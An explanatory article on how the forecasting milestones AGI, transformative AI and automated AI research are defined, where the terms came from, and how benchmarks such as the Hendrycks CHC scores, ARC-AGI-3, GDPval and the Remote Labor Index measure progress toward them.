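# AGI, transformative AI and automated AI research: how the three forecasting milestones are defined, measured and linked

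## What a forecasting milestone is, and why there are three

Researchers, companies, investors and governments try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach certain levels of ability or have certain effects on the world. A *milestone* is the event whose date they estimate, such as the arrival of the first AI system that meets a stated description. Most forecasts of advanced AI concern one of three milestones: artificial general intelligence, transformative AI and automated AI research.

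*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI as capable as people across most cognitive work. An example would be a single system that could handle contracts, audits and bug reports about as well as lawyers, accountants and engineers do. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that sped up science enough to remake the world economy would count, even if it couldn't do some ordinary jobs, such as managing a shop. *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. For example, a company's models might think up experiments, write and run the code, and decide what to try next, producing the next model with little or no human work.

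These descriptions overlap, and someone who expects all three events within a year or two of each other may not bother to separate them. But they are different events, so each needs its own forecast date.

### Why a date needs a definition

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is "AGI 2027", which the report doesn't define. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), compares it with two other forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050. The AI Futures Project, which wrote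 the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that can do an AI company's programming in place of its staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts that at 2028.

The three dates span more than twenty years. Some of that gap may well reflect real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much, because the 2050 date is for a demanding written standard, the 2028 date covers only programming, and the 2027 date is for a milestone Benaich did not define. Benaich later grades each year's predictions (two right, five partly right and three wrong in the last round), and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. That rule can't be applied to a prediction that states no conditions.

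Claims that AGI has already arrived have the same problem. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, such claims are hard to prove or disprove. Musser observed that month, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

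Forecasters can easily make their milestones clearer. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, and that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. This definition is still too loose to serve as a test, but it is specific enough for critics to dispute.

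### Where the three targets came from

Automated AI research is the oldest of the three ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" as each generation built a cleverer one.

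In Good's argument, general ability comes first and automated research follows from it. His machine can design machines because it is already better than people at everything.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he worried about war and arms races between countries whose factories and armies could run themselves. Gubrud defined it as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn and use general knowledge, and can take over the thinking that people do in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs like running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle.

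Gubrud's paper links all three of today's milestones. In it, AI replaces human thinking, the world economy goes through an upheaval in which wage labour stops being its organising principle, and AI systems, once they reach human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning, help to improve themselves as engineers. Gubrud also suspected that real systems would evolve through "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence. If he was right, that is a problem for any milestone defined by comparison with people.

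Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase at the time, and it was later coined again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, *Real AI*. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the term but found every alternative worse, and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. "Strong AI" was an existing term, but philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for a system like the chess computer Deep Blue.

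Goertzel and others wanted the term "AGI" to contrast with *narrow AI*, meaning systems that do one kind of task. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could only play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that "AGI" was an attempt to get the field back to its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, found the term pejorative because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those making no progress.

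The term AGI began as a book title and a name for a research programme. Its promoters did not propose it as a threshold that a system would cross on a particular day, and Goertzel conceded from the start that no real intelligence is totally general and that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning. Forecasters later tried to use the term as a threshold, which explains much of the trouble they have had with it.

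"Transformative AI" came from Holden Karnofsky's work in 2016 helping to decide how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should spend its money. He wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a machine matches a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore defined transformative AI by its effect, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and meant the 
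term to be less restrictive than AGI. For example, AI could qualify by analysing the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, if this sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it lacked many human abilities. Karnofsky thought transformative AI might come within twenty years, partly because it could be achieved in many ways, not all of which require anything resembling a human mind.

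Automated AI research became a target in its own right once people asked whether Good's order of events could be reversed. A system might become good enough at AI research while still falling short elsewhere, and its research might then supply the missing abilities. METR, a group that tests AI systems, writes in its short overview *AGI* that AGI could come sooner if systems that are not yet AGI automate much of the work of improving AI. Companies have started to watch for this too. Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, calls for stronger precautions once a system can do AI research autonomously.

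### Capability, deployment and change in society

Even two people who use the same word for the same kind of system can be dating different moments in its life. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

1. A capability exists. Some AI system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
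2. The capability is in use. Products and ordinary workflows include it, but the effects on society are still small.
3. Society starts to change. The effects begin to show up at scale in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists mostly forecast when it will change society. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

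This removes the contradiction between the two of them, but they can both be right only if fifteen years pass between the first capable system and its large effects on work. That is a substantial claim, and plenty of people would reject it. History offers some support for long gaps. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adopters. But software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. The length of the gap is an empirical question that can't be settled by choosing a definition.

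The stages also help distinguish the milestones. AGI, on most definitions, is a capability. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage, because it is reached only when society has changed or is clearly changing. Automated AI research is a capability that can be put to use unusually quickly, since the company that builds the system is also its first user and does not need to sell it to anyone. It could be well under way before the public hears of it.

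Which stage matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be based on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, whereas policy on jobs and schools can wait for signs of economic change. They also cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

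### What makes a milestone a good one

A milestone is useful to the extent that observers can agree on whether it has happened, it measures what it is meant to measure, and something important follows from it.

These can conflict sharply. Most American lawyers have to pass the bar exam before they can practise, and it is easy to agree on whether an AI has passed it, because there is a score and a pass mark. But passing is a poor measure of an AI's legal ability. When a person passes, we can reasonably assume they have abilities the exam didn't check, such as remembering a client's affairs from one month to the next or noticing that a document is missing, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They don't have to go together in a machine trained on an enormous quantity of legal text. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that a machine's score on such a test doesn't tell us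 it can do what a person with that score could do outside the test. The pass itself also has few practical consequences, since clients need someone to handle a case.

"An AI can practise law as well as a competent lawyer" fixes both faults, but people could disagree about whether that milestone had been reached. Somebody first has to decide which area of law counts, how many cases the AI must handle, and who judges the work. Each decision makes the milestone easier to check but moves it a little further from what people wanted to know.

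A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as an exam used to compare AI systems. Even with a benchmark, people can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached if it doesn't specify the test setup. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose goals the AI has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It would therefore have reached a milestone of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" in the second setup but not the first. Specifying the setup still leaves open what the score measures. One researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* called ARC-AGI-3 a test of one specific part of AGI, and doubted that a single test for the whole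 could ever exist.

Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing *resolution criteria*, the conditions under which a question counts as answered. Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one, each with its own criteria. Forecasters there have put the first at September 2027 and the second at November 2030, about three years apart, though the two questions have nearly the same title. Sarma and colleagues explain that a platform has to choose conditions that someone can verify, which narrows the target. A narrower target is usually easier to hit, so the forecast dates are probably earlier than they would be for AGI in a fuller sense.

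Dates like these are usually *median forecasts*. One person's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. In both cases, the range around the median may be very wide. Metaculus's range around its median of September 2027 ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the system takes. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, at nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded around half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long.

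*Jaggedness* is the tendency of an AI system to be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. Large language models are far broader, but still uneven. This is a problem for any milestone that uses the phrase "human-level", because a jagged system reaches human level on different tasks in different years. Someone who judges the system by its average ability may date AGI years earlier than someone who judges it by its weakest skill, even if they agree on every test result.

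None of the three milestones passes all the tests comfortably. AGI is weakest on agreement, for the reasons that Brockman's and Huang's announcements showed. Transformative AI is important by definition, but observers may be able to confirm it only when it is well advanced, which is late for a warning. Automated AI research is hard to measure partly because a few companies hold the evidence. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders who have to infer the degree of automation from indirect signs to do far worse than the companies themselves. The importance of this milestone also depends on the prediction that AI able to do AI research will quickly produce the other abilities.

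## AGI as matching the range of human thinking

Many researchers define AGI by cognitive ability, meaning how well a system reasons, remembers, learns and perceives compared with people. The best argument for this is that such a definition describes only the AI system. A model that can do everything a good accountant does at a desk keeps that ability even if regulators forbid firms to use it, its owner charges too much, or firms take ten years to reorganise around it. A milestone measured by sales or jobs would depend on all three of these. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so they keep their definition separate from economic ones such as OpenAI's.

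Testers can also check a system's abilities before anyone sells it, which gives earlier warning than a change in wages would. If the system falls short, a profile of its abilities shows which ones are weak.

The main difficulty is deciding how to test whether an AI matches the range of human thinking. Google DeepMind, a large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the AI researcher François Chollet have approached this in quite different ways.

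### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separate two things that the term AGI runs together: how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Performance has six levels:

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
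| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are fluent and literate in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and it may perform far above that level on some tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what people had usually meant by "AGI".

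Dividing AGI into levels lets forecasters replace one vague date with several less vague ones, such as a date for Competent AGI and a later one for Virtuoso AGI.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. They did so because more capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. For example, a hospital could own a system that can diagnose patients on its own and use it only to check doctors' work.

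The levels lack a test. Morris and colleagues didn't fix the list of tasks or say how many count as "most", and other researchers have had trouble placing real systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the table, calls it challenging to pinpoint the stage that current AI has reached. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework as rating current systems "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level, which differs from the rating Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT. Google DeepMind has since tried to fill the gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This approach is close to the one Hendrycks and colleagues had already used.

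### A score from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To turn this into a number, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. The theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at recalling stories also tend to be good at recalling word lists, one memory ability may explain both. The theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow, places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

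One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and made ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
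| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The 10 points in each area are divided among narrow abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

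Many of the tasks are easy for people. In the long-term memory domain, an examiner might ask the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier session, or to sum up the end of a story it read the day before. Neither model scored any points on tasks like these.

The framework lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model to the test, but two graders can arrive at different totals. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now well out of date. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, and the website has no newer score to check the forecast against.

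### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage averages 90%, as does a system that scores 90% in every domain, but the two would be very different to work with. The evenly scoring system would make a few mistakes in every domain, while the one without memory could pass nearly any exam but on Tuesday would retain nothing about a client it advised on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case, call the condition a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

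Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. There are stricter ways to combine the scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean punishes weak domains harder still, and the minimum is just the worst score. All of these belong to one family:

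M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the minimum is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity. For the system with nine perfect domains, the results are:

| Long-term memory score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
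|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50% | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

The stricter measures also have faults. In the example above, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 79 when memory goes from nothing to very poor. It also depends on how zeros are treated. Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. Without this change, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16. In the same example, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks would raise the score from 0 to 25. The minimum avoids this problem, but it changes only when the weakest domain does, so it shows no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. As a compromise, Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

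None of this changes whether a system counts as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at 100%, and each of these measures reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. For the same reason, the choice of weights does not affect whether a system qualifies, as long as every domain has some weight. The equal weights are probably arbitrary, since nobody has shown that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

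Weights and averages do matter to anyone who sets a lower threshold for AGI or forecasts from the trend. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their total scores reaches 100 in early 2029, but a line through their long-term memory scores stays at 0 because both models scored 0.

The choice of tasks and pass marks is harder to defend, because it changes what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits this one with drawing on a century of test construction and specifying an exact comparison group. It adds that the theory's independent origin doesn't extend to the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and certify a pass. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Many graduates would presumably score below 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues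 say represents someone who has mastered everything tested, from calculus to keeping a musical beat.

### Tests designed for people

Psychologists designed these tests for people, so they can overstate or understate a machine's ability. A model may pass a test without having the ability it measures, because its developer trained it on nearly identical questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to reword questions or write new ones, and to treat a good score on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also test narrow abilities one at a time, so their method relies less than a bar exam does on the assumption that abilities occur together.

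The opposite mistake is to fail a machine for lacking a human faculty that it manages without. Models make up for poor long-term memory by rereading long records of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs where context builds up over days or weeks.

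The strength of that reply depends on how well the workarounds work, and they have improved since 2025. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games by using a compact algebraic shorthand it had devised. But people finish most of these games in a few minutes, so this result doesn't tell us much about a job that lasts months. A forecaster who uses the Hendrycks definition has to decide whether good notes count as memory.

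### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by a list of skills, because enough training data can produce high performance on a particular task without much general ability. If two people play a card game equally well, but one got there after five rounds of practice and the other after five thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the test, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The closest equivalent in the Hendrycks framework is "adaptation", the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, which is worth 1 point out of 100.

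ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, 110 of which ARC Prize keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

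Scores depend on the number of actions a system takes. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a strong but typical person needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human figure, later levels count for more than early ones, and unfinished levels score zero. The score for the whole test is the average across games.

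A score of 100% is higher than an ordinary person would get, because h comes only from people who completed the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, GPT-6 Astra almost 100% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra exactly 100% in November. By then, models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%. The highest of these scores come from an adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

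ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even once it could finish the games. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But a run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The claim that AI now learns these games as efficiently as people is therefore true if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money.

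ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. It explained that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which called the result impressive but predicted many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

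ARC scores may also partly reflect what the models were trained on. The two earlier ARC tests used static puzzles that represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, though the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. For this reason, it deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but a company could still train a model on huge numbers of invented games in the same style.

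ARC Prize treats each test as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and writes a new one when AI closes it, which complicates forecasting. A low score is good evidence that a system isn't AGI in Chollet's sense, because it shows that people easily learn something the system doesn't, but a high score shows only that this test no longer reveals such gaps. "AI saturates ARC-AGI-3" was a clear, datable milestone, and AI passed it within eight months, but Chollet's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn.

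### How much of the score belongs to the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model what is on the screen, returns the model's moves and controls how much of the task's history the model can see. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working out each game afresh. It also objected that the harness cut off the oldest moves when the record got long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

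According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. One of its early trials gave it good reason to distrust harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games, but on another game it scored 0% even with the same harness. The researchers had built their own understanding of certain games into the software, which did not help on others.

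OpenAI's settings differ in kind because they contain no hints about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. ARC Prize now accepts results from both the standard and adapted setups and labels them separately, on the grounds that they measure different things. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

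Software built for the test can also help a weaker model score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's result in the standard setup, but the two were tested on different sets of games, and it would be odd to conclude from the scores that Frieder's system is closer to AGI.

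It makes sense to define the milestone for a complete system, including any general-purpose software its users normally get, and to exclude anything built for the test. People also do better with a notebook, and we still credit them with the work. By that rule, OpenAI's settings are fair and Frieder's system doesn't qualify. The standard setup is still better for comparing models from different companies, but it understates what those models can do for their users.

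## AGI as doing most paid work

Some definitions of AGI are based on jobs rather than mental abilities. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers also use work as a standard in questions about high-level machine intelligence or the full automation of labour.

If AGI is defined by paid work, nobody has to decide which abilities make up intelligence or how to weight them. Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how many points hearing is worth compared with reasoning, but employers and clients already put a price on most kinds of work.

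Work is also harder to fake than an exam because it exposes weaknesses that examiners didn't think to test. An AI that passes the bar exam but forgets what a client said last month will handle the client's case badly.

The strongest reason to define AGI by work is probably that the ability to do most jobs has more direct consequences than, for example, a perfect score on a memory test. If AI can do most jobs better than people, employers have an obvious reason to use it, and wages could change a great deal.

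OpenAI's definition only requires a system to do the work better than people, whether or not anyone uses it, so it mostly doesn't depend on prices or regulation, as a measure based on sales or jobs would. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition for RAND, and say that it emphasises measurable performance on tasks over economic transformation. Definitions that require a certain rate of economic growth are closer to definitions of transformative AI.

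### What the wording leaves open

Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified as AGI, at least by OpenAI's standard. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, noting, for example, that the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. But she also thought the term "AGI" was too vague to be worth arguing about much. OpenAI has also used other wordings. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work.

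Nearly every term in the charter's definition is ambiguous. OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. If an AI drafted contracts better than lawyers do but a lawyer still had to check each one, some people would call it a tool rather than a highly autonomous system. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because thousands of specialised programs for tasks like preparing tax returns or reading X-rays might together outperform people at most work without any of them being general.

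"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets the definition as meaning that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. This interpretation covers all three. It also suggests that an AI doing accounting should be compared with accountants rather than random people, because employers don't hire at random. It doesn't settle whether those accountants should be typical or excellent.

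OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, so on a literal reading AGI might require robots that can clean hotels and build houses. Many people leave physical work out. Fortune (2025), for example, described OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", a phrase that isn't in the charter. METR limits its own definition to non-physical work but is stricter in other ways. It requires AI to automate the vast majority of that work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months.

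It is also unclear whether the definition refers to current or future jobs. When AI makes a task cheap, clients may stop paying people for it and pay for something else instead. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting as AI use grew and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. If "work" means the jobs of 2018, AI gets closer to the milestone as it improves. If it means whatever employers pay people for at the time, the milestone may keep moving away, because people will tend to move into work that AI does badly.

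### Most tasks or most wages

"Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. If an AI outperformed a hypothetical law firm's staff at everything except negotiation and court work, whether that counted as most of the firm's work could depend on which measure was used.

| Work | Tasks | Hours | Wages | AI does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and letters | 600 | 150 | $6,000 | Yes |
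| Document review | 300 | 300 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Negotiation and court work | 100 | 500 | $100,000 | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **950** | **$124,000** | |
| **AI's share** | **90%** | **47%** | **19%** | |

If the whole economy looked like this firm, the AI would easily count as AGI by number of tasks, narrowly miss by hours, and fall far short by wages.

The task count also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the firm listed each of its 100 negotiations and court cases as 20 separate steps, and the AI was worse at all of them, the AI's share of tasks would drop from 90% to 31%. Measuring the share by wages avoids this problem, but AI can change the wages. Once the AI has made forms and document review nearly free, almost all of the firm's remaining wages go to negotiation and court work, and the AI's share falls towards zero. A forecaster who uses wages should therefore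 fix them at a particular year's levels.

### Matching the best experts

Some forecasters avoid these choices by setting a much higher standard. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project use the milestone "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. According to Todd, the AI Futures Project defines this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

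This definition settles which humans the AI is compared with and leaves out physical work. The method of counting also matters much less, since an AI that is worse than good lawyers in court fails whether we count tasks or wages. But the definition is expensive to check, because testers would need leading experts in every field and judges who could tell whose work was better.

TED-AI could also arrive too late to give warning of changes in employment. An AI that matched an ordinary accountant at a tenth of the price could replace many accountants, even if the best accountants were still better. Despite its faults, the looser definition is more useful for studying employment.

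### Tests made from real work

OpenAI's GDPval test covers an unusually wide range of jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer as an account manager at a medical equipment maker. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

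In February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Taken literally, this means it outperformed people at most of the work in the test. The standard GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set very high, won 50% and tied 21%. It therefore did most of the work at least as well as people, as RAND's definition requires, but did not meet OpenAI's requirement of outperforming them at most of it.

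Hardly anyone took these scores to mean that AGI had arrived, and Brand and Burnham give good reasons not to. The model gets a complete brief with all the necessary files and submits its work once, while an office worker has to find out what the client wants, look for information in several places and revise. Brand and Burnham expect that even if a model scored very high, people would spend more of their time planning and checking, while AI did the tasks in between.

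Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity and leaves out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for tracking what the newest models are worth, but a test of whether AI can do *most* work has to include the industries where it makes little difference.

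The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that clients paid for, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated adverts and 3D models. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The median project cost $200 and the average $633. A few large projects therefore account for much of the value, so it helps that Scale AI measures the dollar value of the projects an AI completes as well as their number.

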